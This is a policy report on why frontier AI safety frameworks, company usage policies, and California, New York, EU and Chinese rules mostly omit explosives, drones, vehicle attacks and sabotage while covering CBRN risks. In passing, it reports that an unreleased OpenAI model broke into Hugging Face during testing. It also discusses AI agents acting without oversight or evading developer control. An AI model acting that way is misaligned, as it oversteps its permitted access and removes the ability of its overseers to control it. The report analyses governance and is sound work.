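# Explosives, Drones, Vehicle Attacks and Physical Sabotage in Frontier AI Risk Assessment

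## What CBRNE means and what a frontier AI risk framework does

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials. CBRNE adds explosives, usually only "high-yield" explosives, meaning bombs large enough to cause heavy casualties. Soldiers, police and emergency planners use both abbreviations. Since 2023, the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, have used "CBRN" for a group of risks that they test their models for. They worry that someone who could not build such a weapon alone could do it with a model's help.

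Most terrorists use simpler means. They plant bombs, arm drones, drive vehicles into crowds, or attack infrastructure with fire and guns. These conventional methods do not fit neatly into the categories that AI developers borrowed from arms control and emergency planning.

### "Weapon of mass destruction"

"Weapon of mass destruction" (WMD) has no single meaning, although many people treat it as a synonym for "CBRN weapon". After the Boston Marathon bombing, Siemon Wezeman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute said that people had used the term loosely since it was coined, probably in 1937, and that US official terminology alone seemed to contain some 50 definitions (Common Dreams, 2013).

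Diplomats mostly use a definition of weapons of mass destruction from 1948, when the United Nations Commission for Conventional Armaments needed to settle which weapons lay outside its remit. The commission listed atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. It left out ordinary explosives because they fell within its remit, so the line between mass-destruction and conventional weapons partly reflected a division of work between committees.

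US criminal law defines WMD differently. Congress made the use of a WMD a federal crime in 1994. The U.S. Code's *Use of weapons of mass destruction* (2020), section 2332a of Title 18, lists "any destructive device" first in its definition, followed by weapons involving toxic chemicals, biological agents or radiation. Section 921, the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, defines "destructive device" to include explosive, incendiary and poison gas bombs, grenades, mines, all but the smallest rockets and missiles, and similar devices. Neither section sets a minimum number of deaths or a minimum yield for bombs, so a single hand grenade qualifies. Congress rewrote the chemical clause in 1996 and the biological clause in 2002 but left the clause on destructive devices unchanged, and it remains in a recent release of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*.

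Federal prosecutors used this law against Dzhokhar Tsarnaev for the Boston bombing, which killed three people. The charge prompted a reader to ask The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Q&A on the News* for the legal definition of a WMD. Wezeman said people found the label "weird" for such bombs.

Congress has also defined "weapon of mass destruction" (WMD) much more narrowly. Under *50 USC 2302*, a WMD is a weapon that can kill or seriously injure "a significant number of people" through chemicals, a disease organism or radiation. This definition includes a vague test of scale and omits explosives, so the Boston bombs are WMDs under Title 18 but not under Title 50.

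Seth Carus, a specialist on these weapons at the US National Defense University, sorted definitions of "weapons of mass destruction" into six groups. He found that soldiers and diplomats mostly share a core meaning, but law enforcement uses the term differently. Local police definitions can also differ from the federal statute. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Weapons of Mass Destruction, Definitions* applies the term to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or "large explosive" weapons. The word "large" excludes grenades, which Title 18 covers.

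### How planners added the "E" and dropped it

American forces first grouped these weapons as NBC (nuclear, biological, chemical) or ABC (atomic, biological, chemical). Domestic Preparedness, a publication for emergency managers, says CBRNE became common in their field after the term WMD. The new abbreviation suited people who must plan for any mass-casualty event, whatever its cause.

US military doctrine adopted the "E" and later removed it. Joint Publication 3-41 is the guidance for forces that help after a CBRNE attack or accident. In the October 2006 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff put high-yield explosives in the title and planned for them together with the other four hazards. The glossary also listed high explosives among weapons of mass destruction.

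The Joint Chiefs of Staff then dropped explosives from the title of *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Consequence Management* (2012). According to the summary of changes, the new edition has no doctrine for explosives incidents "because of the lack of a residual hazard". A nerve agent or radioactive dust can stay where it lands, so responders need protective suits and decontamination, whereas a bomb leaves casualties and rubble but normally no contamination. The Joint Chiefs based the decision on what troops have to do after an attack and did not claim that bombs had become less deadly.

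The E remained in the names of units. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Response* (2016) still lists the Army's 20th Chemical, Biological, Radiological, Nuclear, Explosives Command among the forces available for incidents abroad. The Defense Department's general definition of WMD also changed. *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem* (Franklin, 2019) quotes a version that covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons "capable of a high order of destruction or causing mass casualties".

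Writers on AI risk mostly use "CBRN", without the "E" for explosives. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that the term is sometimes extended to CBRNE, then works through a biological example. Adding the "E" would do little to cover conventional attacks, because it would include large bombs but leave out small ones, vehicle rammings, arson and gunfire.

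### How a frontier framework works

A frontier framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests its most capable models for and what it does when a model is dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023. More than a dozen companies had followed by June 2025, after developers signed voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. The clearest general account is the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the account comes from companies that write the frameworks.

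**Choosing the risks.** Developers keep the list short on purpose and handle other harms through ordinary policies. The Forum gives four features that make a risk suitable for a framework:

- The model adds to the danger, and is more than an equally good substitute for a search engine or another existing tool.
- The harm could be severe and large in scale.
- A credible path leads from the model to that harm, even if the outcome is unlikely.
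- The harm could come at once or be irreversible, which leaves little time to react.

By mid-2025 the Forum saw a consensus forming on three domains: CBRN threats, advanced cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour by AI systems. Each member's framework covered at least two of them. The Forum allowed for more domains to be added as evidence develops.

**Modelling the threat.** Analysts next work out how an attacker might use a model. They can start from a catastrophe and reason back to the help an attacker would need, or start from what a model can do and ask how someone might misuse it. The Forum recommends doing both. A finished scenario specifies the kind of attacker, the tasks where the model would help and the other tools involved. Chin breaks the CBRN case into a hazard (a model with the relevant capabilities), an event (the release of an agent) and a consequence (mass injury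 and death). An analyst could use the same structure for a bombing.

A threshold is a stated level of capability or risk that triggers safeguards or a halt to release or training. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two kinds. A model reaches an enabling capability threshold when it could contribute to extreme harm if the developer released it without further protection. For chemical weapons, that might be when a model can guide a person with little training through work that once required a well-resourced state. An acceptable deployment threshold applies after that point and concerns whether safeguards have reduced the danger enough for the developer to release the model or train it further.

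The developer then tests the model against the capability threshold. Evaluators may ask it expert questions, have specialists probe it, or compare how people perform with and without it. If the model stays below the threshold, the developer can proceed as usual. If the model crosses it, the developer must add safeguards and hold the model back unless it judges them sufficient. The Forum calls this an "if-then" structure. It is attractive because a company can commit to a response before the danger exists, without paying for the safeguards yet.

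If a developer leaves a risk off the list in the first step, that risk gets no threshold, so no test result can trigger any action. The developer may still forbid the conduct in its usage policy, the rules on what customers may do with its models, which it enforces through refusals, monitoring and bans. Researchers can check part of that enforcement by measuring the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines to answer. But the refusal rate doesn't measure how much the model's answers would help an attacker, which is what a threshold concerns.

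### Owner, severity bar, uplift and marginal risk

The *owner* of a risk is the team or public body accountable for assessing it and acting on the result. Under the 2012 doctrine of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, for example, the Department of Homeland Security leads the federal response to CBRN incidents inside the United States, and the State Department leads it for incidents abroad. Several bodies can take an interest in a risk without any of them owning it.

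A *severity bar* is the number of deaths or amount of damage above which a document calls a harm severe or catastrophic. The British government's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites as a model, sets it at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. Chin uses "several million fatalities" as an example of catastrophe. Chin's death toll is more than a thousand times higher, and a bombing that kills 300 people falls below both bars. The Forum acknowledges that developers have no standard figure.

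*Uplift* is how much a model improves an attacker's chance of success, speed or scale, compared with other available resources. Suppose that 10 of 100 novices complete a planning exercise with a search engine, and 15 of another 100 complete it with a search engine and a model. The uplift in success is five percentage points. This figure depends on the comparison group. If the first group had no internet access, fewer of them would probably succeed, and the same 15 successes would represent a larger uplift.

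*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. It depends on uplift, how many people would attempt the attack, and how much harm each success would do. It also depends on the baseline, so a new model adds almost no risk if anyone can already download an equally helpful one.

Developers disagree on that last point. Some measure risk against what was available on a fixed date, and others against what is available when they release a model. The Frontier Model Forum sees problems with both. A fixed baseline may handicap a careful company while its rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which many small additions, each acceptable alone, build up. If ten successive models each raised the risk by 3 percent over the one before, the total would rise by about 34 percent, even though no single release accounted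 for much of the increase.

### The four conventional methods and their boundaries

*Explosives* covers bombs and similar devices of any size, including those well below "high-yield". *Weaponized drones* are uncrewed craft that an attacker uses to carry a weapon or to strike a target directly. In a *vehicle attack*, the attacker uses the vehicle itself as the weapon, normally by driving a car or truck into people. *Physical sabotage* is damage to infrastructure by physical means such as arson, gunfire or explosives, rather than by cyberattack.

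Real attacks often fit more than one of these descriptions, so the borderline cases need a rule.

| Attack | Category |
|---|---|
| A bomb inside a car or truck | Explosives |
| A car or truck driven into a crowd | Vehicle attack |
| A drone carrying explosives, whatever its target | Weaponized drones |
| Arson, gunfire or a planted bomb against a power grid | Physical sabotage |
| Malicious software that shuts down a power grid | Cyberattack, outside the four methods |

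Attacks involving vehicles are classified by what causes the harm. A vehicle bombing is an explosives attack because the truck only transports the bomb. An attacker who rams a crowd while carrying bombs that never explode has carried out a vehicle attack. US law makes a similar distinction. Section 921 of the U.S. Code excludes any device "neither designed nor redesigned for use as a weapon" from its definition of a destructive device, so the term covers a truck bomb but, on the plain wording, not an ordinary truck.

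Drones are an exception to that logic. They get their own category, even though the explosive causes the deaths, because a drone changes what an attacker can reach and from how far away, and because its navigation and control raise questions about AI that a parked truck does not. This leads to some double counting, since a database that sorts attacks by weapon may list the same strike as a bombing.

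Whether a frontier framework covers an attack on a power grid can depend on the method rather than the result. Gunfire and malicious software can black out the same town, but only the software falls under the cyber domain that these frameworks already cover. A developer may therefore have a detailed threshold for blackouts caused by malicious software and none for those caused by gunfire.

### The puzzle

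Terrorist attacks using bombs, drones, vehicles and sabotage have killed many more people than those using chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. American prosecutors can charge the maker of one small bomb with using a weapon of mass destruction. Yet the frameworks that AI developers wrote to keep their models from contributing to mass harm seldom set a threshold for these methods or make anyone responsible for them. Did developers consider these methods and find that AI adds too little to matter, or did they adopt a list of risks that already left them out?

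## Explosives, drones, vehicles and sabotage in company frameworks

The current frameworks of OpenAI, Google and Meta contain no threshold for bombs, vehicle attacks, weaponized drones or physical sabotage. Meta comes closest, with a sample scenario about drone swarms that it has not yet turned into a test. Explosives get more attention in usage policies and from the staff who enforce them. Anthropic, for example, has a usage rule, a test and a staff role that cover high-yield explosives.

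### What the frameworks cover

OpenAI has two frameworks that set very different bars for how severe a harm must be. One, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is its policy on its most dangerous models and tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Models that reach the "High" threshold for any of these need safeguards before release, and models that reach the "Critical" threshold need them during development too. OpenAI keeps five more capabilities, including nuclear and radiological ones, on a research list without thresholds, and neither list includes explosives.

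OpenAI calls a harm "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It set the bar this high so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and says its other safety measures deal with many smaller harms. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates to December 2023, because it no longer fit the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

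OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) published it in May and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. The newer document has a much lower bar, counting a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. If "thousands" in the Preparedness Framework means at least 2,000, that framework's bar is at least 40 times as high.

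A single large bomb could kill more than 50 people, but helping someone with a bombing fits none of the four categories OpenAI currently assesses under that definition: cyber offense, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model that carried out a bombing by itself might count as loss of control, because that category includes a model acting on its own in a way that would be murder or assault if a person did it.

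Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers three domains of misuse (CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation), along with risks from automated AI research and from misaligned models. It distinguishes "severe" harm from harm that is "significant but not severe", but does not define either by a number of deaths or a dollar amount. Until April 2026, its thresholds covered only severe harm. Google then added a lower threshold for CBRN, which a model reaches when it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of attacks causing significant harm.

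That change suggests the size of attacks alone does not explain why Google leaves out conventional ones. The company now tracks help with chemical attacks that fall short of its severe level, but has no equivalent for bombs that might kill as many people.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, also from April 2026, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta requires an outcome to be "catastrophic", meaning large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible, but gives no figure. Meta also lists emerging risks that may deserve thresholds later. One of these, "physical autonomy", overlaps with two of the conventional methods. In Meta's sample scenario, an AI system automates machinery, such as a swarm of commercial drones, to hurt people or destroy infrastructure much more easily than human operators could.

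Meta's scenario only partly overlaps with the attacks covered in this report. It requires the model to control the machines without meaningful human supervision, which excludes a person who flies one drone on a model's advice and saboteurs who use arson or gunfire. Meta also worries that AI systems running power grids or water treatment plants could cause harm, either on their own or after an attacker exploits them, but this differs from a person attacking a substation.

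Meta considers its methods for evaluating physical autonomy too immature to set a threshold. It may begin with a test that could rule out danger, such as whether a model can fly a drone to a specific piece of furniture in a simple simulation. If the model fails, Meta could conclude that it can't do such things in the real world. If the model completes moderately complex tasks of this kind, Meta could test it in a controlled physical setting.

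| Framework | Conventional method among its risk categories? | Threshold for it? | Severity bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | No | No | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | No | No | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from one incident |
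| Google, Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026) | No | No | No figure |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework (April 2026) | Drone swarms and destruction of infrastructure by automated machinery, as an emerging risk | No | No figure |

Anthropic's framework has changed too much for a simple entry in the table. In May 2025 Anthropic specified thresholds for autonomous AI research and development and for CBRN weapons, without the "E" for explosives that some frameworks add. It has since reorganized the policy, and version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, is built around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and risk reports. The 2025 thresholds show Anthropic's starting categories and may not match its current rules.

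The table also leaves out Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 survey of its members, who included Microsoft and Amazon, doesn't make clear whether either company mentions a conventional method.

Developers treat even the four CBRN risks unequally. OpenAI builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats and prioritizes biological evaluations, because biological attacks could do the most harm. It argues that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Meta lists nuclear and radiological risks as emerging, alongside physical autonomy, because it sees access to materials as the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon. Explosives are therefore not the only risk without a threshold, but OpenAI and Meta name the nuclear risk and commit to more research on it, which they do not do for explosives. The section "The argument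 that AI adds little to these methods" covers developers' reasons for choosing their categories.

Listing a risk in a framework doesn't guarantee that the company will test for it either. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI decided to handle persuasion outside the framework, through its guidelines for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. A year later "harmful manipulation" became one of the four categories in the Frontier Governance Framework, but OpenAI still has no settled tiers for it and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. The same could happen with explosives if a law led a company to add them to its framework.

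### Usage policies, filters and staff

Usage policies cover many more harms than frameworks because they don't require a harm to reach a minimum severity. A company can forbid help with any bomb, whether it would kill one person or a thousand.

Anthropic's usage policy has specifically covered high-yield explosives since 2025. The version announced that August, which took effect on September 15, bans using the company's Claude models to develop them, as well as CBRN weapons. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) summarizes some of the changes, including new rules on cyberattacks and looser ones on political content, but does not mention explosives.

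Anthropic also tests its models for explosives risks. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's Safeguards team, which writes the usage policy, helps shape training, tests new models and enforces the rules. For high-risk domains, including cyber harm and "CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats), the team measures uplift with government bodies and private companies, and a threshold needs this kind of test.

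Anthropic's description treats CBRNE as one domain, so it's hard to tell how much of this testing concerns explosives. A programme devoted almost entirely to biology would fit the same label. The company also doesn't tie a result on explosives to any fixed response. It says that testing may indicate a need for more guardrails, which leaves the decision to the people who see the result.

Anthropic has gone further in staffing and created a policy post for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives. Whoever holds the post would own the "E" in the ordinary sense, as the named specialist responsible for the company's rules on large bombs. There is weaker evidence that this person could delay a model. Like the abbreviation, the post does not cover small bombs, vehicle attacks, drones or sabotage, which presumably fall to whoever handles violence or terrorism in general. Anthropic does consult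 outside specialists in terrorism and radicalization, who test its models with difficult prompts to help the team find gaps in its policies.

Developers of content filters made a similar choice about large bombs. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, groups high-yield explosives with CBRN weapons in a hazard category called "indiscriminate weapons". Meta's Llama Guard, a model that screens the prompts and answers of other models, uses the same category. Meta therefore groups large bombs with chemical weapons when it filters content, but not when it decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. The filter is meant to recognize forbidden answers, not to estimate how many people they could help someone kill.

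OpenAI has expanded its rules on violence without tying them to a category of weapon. On October 30, 2026, it announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons and equipment used and how the attackers obtained them, even if the information is available on other websites. The limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). ChatGPT will also become more cautious when a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, and OpenAI is working to apply those stricter limits to anyone it believes is under 18.

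Under OpenAI's new measures, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat with someone who appears fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny points out that the company gave no breakdown, so the figure does not show how many cases involved bombs, vehicles or any planned attack.

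### Following a vehicle bomb through two frameworks

If a developer's staff find, before release, that a new model would give a novice substantial help with a vehicle bombing that the bomb's maker expects to kill 150 people, what happens next depends on whether the developer's framework covers that kind of finding.

**OpenAI.** The expected death toll is three times the threshold in the Frontier Governance Framework, so the attack meets OpenAI's general definition of systemic risk. The next step is to assign it to a category, but none fits. The attack involves no cyberattack, CBRN weapon or manipulation of public opinion, and a human remains in control.

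- **Team:** The Safety Advisory Group, a body of senior staff, recommends whether OpenAI should accept a model's remaining risk. Its members could raise the finding and propose a new category. No team has explosives as its assigned risk.
- **Test:** None. OpenAI has tiers for cyber offense, CBRN and loss of control, and none of them asks about bombs.
- **Consequence:** None that follows automatically. Managers could still hold the model back, since OpenAI describes its risk assessment as holistic.

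The framework might matter more after an attack than before one. Under OpenAI's incident response plan, staff investigate many kinds of safety incidents and check whether the company must report them. The plan would very probably apply if someone used a model to help kill 150 people with a bomb.

The older Preparedness Framework would exclude the bomb at an earlier stage. A death toll of 150 is far below the threshold of "thousands", and well over a thousand people would also have to be injured to make up the difference.

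If the bomb were a chemical weapon that would kill the same 150 people, OpenAI would ask whether the model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model that can do this reaches the second of three tiers, and OpenAI won't deploy it until safeguards bring the risk down to an acceptable level. This test doesn't include a number of deaths. Companies use severity bars mainly to choose their categories. Once a category is in the framework, the threshold measures capability, so help with modest attacks can count as well as help with enormous ones.

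**Meta.** Meta's framework is clearer about who is in charge. The Director of Alignment and Risk runs the assessment, and the Chief AI Officer supervises the process and approves deployment. Either could ask for more testing.

- **Team:** These two officers, with reviewers from several disciplines. They are responsible for the framework as a whole, and explosives have no assigned place in it.
- **Test:** None for a bomb in a truck with a human driver. If an AI system steered the vehicle, the attack would resemble Meta's physical autonomy scenario, which has no threshold yet.
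- **Consequence:** Meta would rate the model on chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. If it scored "moderate or lower" on all of them, the prescribed action would be "Deploy", however useful it was to a bomber. Meta adds that final decisions may take other factors into account.

Meta has a procedure for adding risks, in which its staff hold workshops with experts to look for new catastrophic outcomes. A candidate must meet four criteria. A vehicle bomb would meet at least two, because there is a plausible path from the model to the harm and the harm is immediate. Meta gives no numerical threshold for "catastrophic", so it is unclear whether 150 deaths would qualify.

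The hardest criterion to meet is probably "net new", which requires that nobody could achieve the same outcome with existing tools. People built vehicle bombs long before language models existed, but Meta phrases the criterion in terms of scale, cost and the kind of attacker, so a model that let an isolated novice do what previously took an organized group might qualify. Determining this would require an uplift test, and Meta's framework has none for explosives.

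### What only a threshold can do

The bomber in this example would be more likely to violate a company's usage policy than to fall under its framework. At Anthropic, classifiers (models trained to detect particular violations) check conversations as they happen. When one detects a problem, the Safeguards team's systems can add instructions that steer the answer or, in narrow cases, stop Claude from responding. Investigators can warn the user or close the account. They also look for patterns across many accounts and monitor forums where malicious users gather.

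All of this happens after release, but a policy team can also influence a launch. While testing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found that the tool could increase spam. Although it had no threshold for spam, the company built new detection methods before launch and gave itself the option to disable the tool for suspicious accounts. A specialist in explosives could presumably persuade colleagues to make similar changes.

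A threshold reduces the need for persuasion, because a company that has already committed to a response will find it harder to argue the danger away when a launch is close. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and paused work on it. It also suspended about two weeks of training aimed at deployment, according to Constantin, and required new monitoring that added roughly 20 percent to computing costs. The threshold wasn't the only cause, since another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had met the threshold and would need stronger safeguards. If OpenAI had found Astra equally good at helping bombers, no threshold would have applied.

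Thresholds also lead companies to measure a model without its protections. Meta typically assesses a version from before it added safety mitigations, and may train a copy that never refuses, to find out what an attacker could get if the safeguards failed. It then tests the safeguards separately. On one set of questions relevant to biological weapons, Meta's example of an acceptable result is that the model refuses or answers safely at least 80 percent of the time, and at least 40 percent of the time under typical attempts to get round its safeguards. Outsiders can dispute whether 40 percent is enough, but Meta's framework contains no comparable figures for explosives.

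The two layers differ most when a company publishes a model's weights, the numerical values that make it work. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot close accounts or monitor chats. Google warns that releasing weights may let people remove the safeguards built into a model. A usage policy can still forbid building bombs with such a model, but the developer can do little to enforce that rule. The developer's main control is therefore the decision whether to release the weights, and frameworks govern that decision only for the risks they include. Protection against theft of the weights is limited in the same way. Google recommends a specific level of security for the weights of any model that reaches its main CBRN threshold, but has no corresponding recommendation for a model that is dangerous because of the information it can provide about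 explosives.

A threshold does not ensure that a company has a capable team to apply it. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. That team assesses the risks OpenAI already treats as its most serious. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Companies can also weaken the response a threshold triggers. In April 2026, Meta changed its prescribed response for a model at its critical level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for one at its high level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The same revision made the thresholds easier to reach. A model previously had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, but now in most cases it only needs to "substantially contribute" to one. The new wording would suit conventional attacks better, because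 a model could substantially help a bomber but could hardly be the only possible source of information.

When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it also considers what other public models can do and how well their developers safeguard them. If rivals offer similar help with few safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own model adds little risk. If Google set a threshold for explosives on the same terms, its decision would depend partly on how easily people could get the same help from competitors' models.

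## The same methods in laws, codes and government testing

California and New York have passed laws on catastrophic AI risk that do not cover a bombing planned with a model's help, however many people it kills. The European Union's code of practice allows developers to consider such an attack but does not require them to. China's framework names missiles but no other conventional weapon. American officials mainly test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, although the White House's AI plan also mentions explosives.

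These gaps concern only the duties of AI developers, since the bomber still commits a serious crime.

### California and New York

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It requires developers of the largest models to publish a frontier framework and comply with it if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for "catastrophic risk". The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, defines that term by the size of the harm and the model's part in it.

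The severity bar is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The model must contribute materially to that harm by doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
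- evading the control of its developer or user.

A large bomb could easily meet the severity threshold, especially since serious injuries count. Killing three people and seriously injuring 50 would be enough. But helping someone build the bomb fits nothing on the list, because legislators left out explosives and a human remains in charge. The same is true if a person uses a model's advice to drive into a crowd, fly an armed drone or set fire to a substation.

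A drone attack that killed 60 people would not count if a person directed it with an AI agent's advice, but it would count if the agent carried it out unsupervised, because the same conduct by a person would be murder.

Physical sabotage is harder to fit within the definition, even when no human is involved, because the list of crimes omits arson and vandalism. If an AI agent wrecked a power station with heavy machinery, causing $2 billion in damage but hurting nobody, the attack would probably fall outside the definition unless the agent had escaped human control or its method amounted to a cyberattack. If the agent did the same damage with malicious software and without oversight, the attack would qualify.

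SB 53 also excludes risks from information that people can already find in substantially similar form outside a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model the law regulates. A developer therefore couldn't use this exclusion by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. But even if legislators added explosives to the list, a developer could argue that its model had only repeated what was in a library. That argument would be weaker if the model had corrected a novice's mistakes or adapted a plan to the attacker's circumstances.

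Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but an ordinary bombing planned with a chatbot would not normally count as one. The main exception is when someone steals or tampers with a model's weights and this results in any death or injury, which the developer must report whatever the weapon. A bombing planned with a stolen model might therefore have to be reported.

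Lowering the bill's severity threshold would not make it cover conventional attacks, such as a bombing planned by a human. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes an earlier version with a threshold of more than 100 people, which legislators later halved.

New York's original RAISE Act covered "critical harm", defined by a threshold of at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the 50-person threshold and the exclusion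 for public information. Some accounts still give the superseded threshold of 100 deaths.

New York gives developers less time to report an incident, generally 72 hours. It also makes it easier to add explosives to the law later. From 2028, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services must publish an annual report that can recommend changes to any part of the law. California's annual review of definitions covers which models and developers fall under SB 53, but not which risks count as catastrophic. Legislators in either state would still have to pass an amendment.

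### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Companies can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

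*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every company following it to assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Bombs, vehicle attacks and physical sabotage are not among them. Some secondary accounts give the first risk as CBRNE, but the code's own term is CBRN.

The code also requires companies to look for other systemic risks, which could include bombings. Staff start with five broad types of risk, including risks to safety and to public security. They must draw on examples that include risks to critical infrastructure and risks from violent or radicalizing content. They also consider what could make a model dangerous, such as an ability to control physical systems, which could cover weaponized drones. Another item they consider is CBRN capabilities "and other such weapon acquisition or proliferation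 capabilities". "Such" might mean weapons comparable to CBRN or weapons more generally, so the phrase could cover explosives but doesn't clearly do so.

A candidate risk must then meet the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which has no minimum number of deaths but is still demanding:

- **The risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities.** If an old model helps a bomber just as well, the risk probably fails here. If only the newest models can guide a novice through the whole task, it might pass.
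- **It must significantly affect the EU market.** Reasonably foreseeable harm to public safety or security can satisfy this condition, so a campaign of bombings is a better candidate than a single small one.
- **The effect must be able to spread at scale across the value chain.** The damage from one bomb is local, but a model that helps bombers can reach millions of users through many companies' products. A developer could reasonably argue either side.

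Samwald and colleagues list further features that make a risk more likely to be systemic. Bombings have several of them, since the harm is sudden and irreversible and a few people can cause a great deal of it. When in doubt, companies must interpret the list of risks in good faith and consider how likely and severe the harm is. A developer could therefore decide to assess explosives. The code would then require it to write attack scenarios, evaluate the model and decide whether the risk was acceptable, usually with independent outside evaluators. But the developer uses its own judgement about whether to assess explosives, whereas it must always assess CBRN risks.

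The EU and California also differ on AI systems that act alone. The EU code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. If someone orders an AI agent to carry out a drone attack and then leaves it unsupervised, the attack does not clearly fit this definition, because the agent may still be following its orders. California's definition fits better because it depends on whether anyone was meaningfully supervising the agent, whatever its original orders.

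The EU code is much broader once harm has occurred. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web version of the code, a company must file an initial report within 10 days of learning that its model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to a person's death. The deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and 15 days for serious harm to health or property. These rules apply regardless of the weapon, so a company must report a fatal car ramming if its model's help led to it.

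Under the code, companies must analyze the causes of a serious incident, including the model's relevant outputs and any safeguards that failed, and must consider such incidents when they next identify systemic risks. A bombing could therefore lead a company to add explosives to its list of systemic risks. The code also directs companies to consider near misses, which could include a foiled plot.

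### China

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released on September 15, 2025, comes from a national standards committee guided by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version as a governance "toolbox" and not a new hard law. The second version gives more detailed instructions but is still a technical document, so leaving out bombs doesn't have the same legal effect as it does in California.

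The framework names missiles in its warning about losing control over "knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons", which Carnegie Endowment (2025) quotes and sees as part of a deeper discussion of catastrophic risks. But the explanation under that heading, as quoted at greater length in China Daily, describes extremists or terrorists using AI to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and does not mention missiles.

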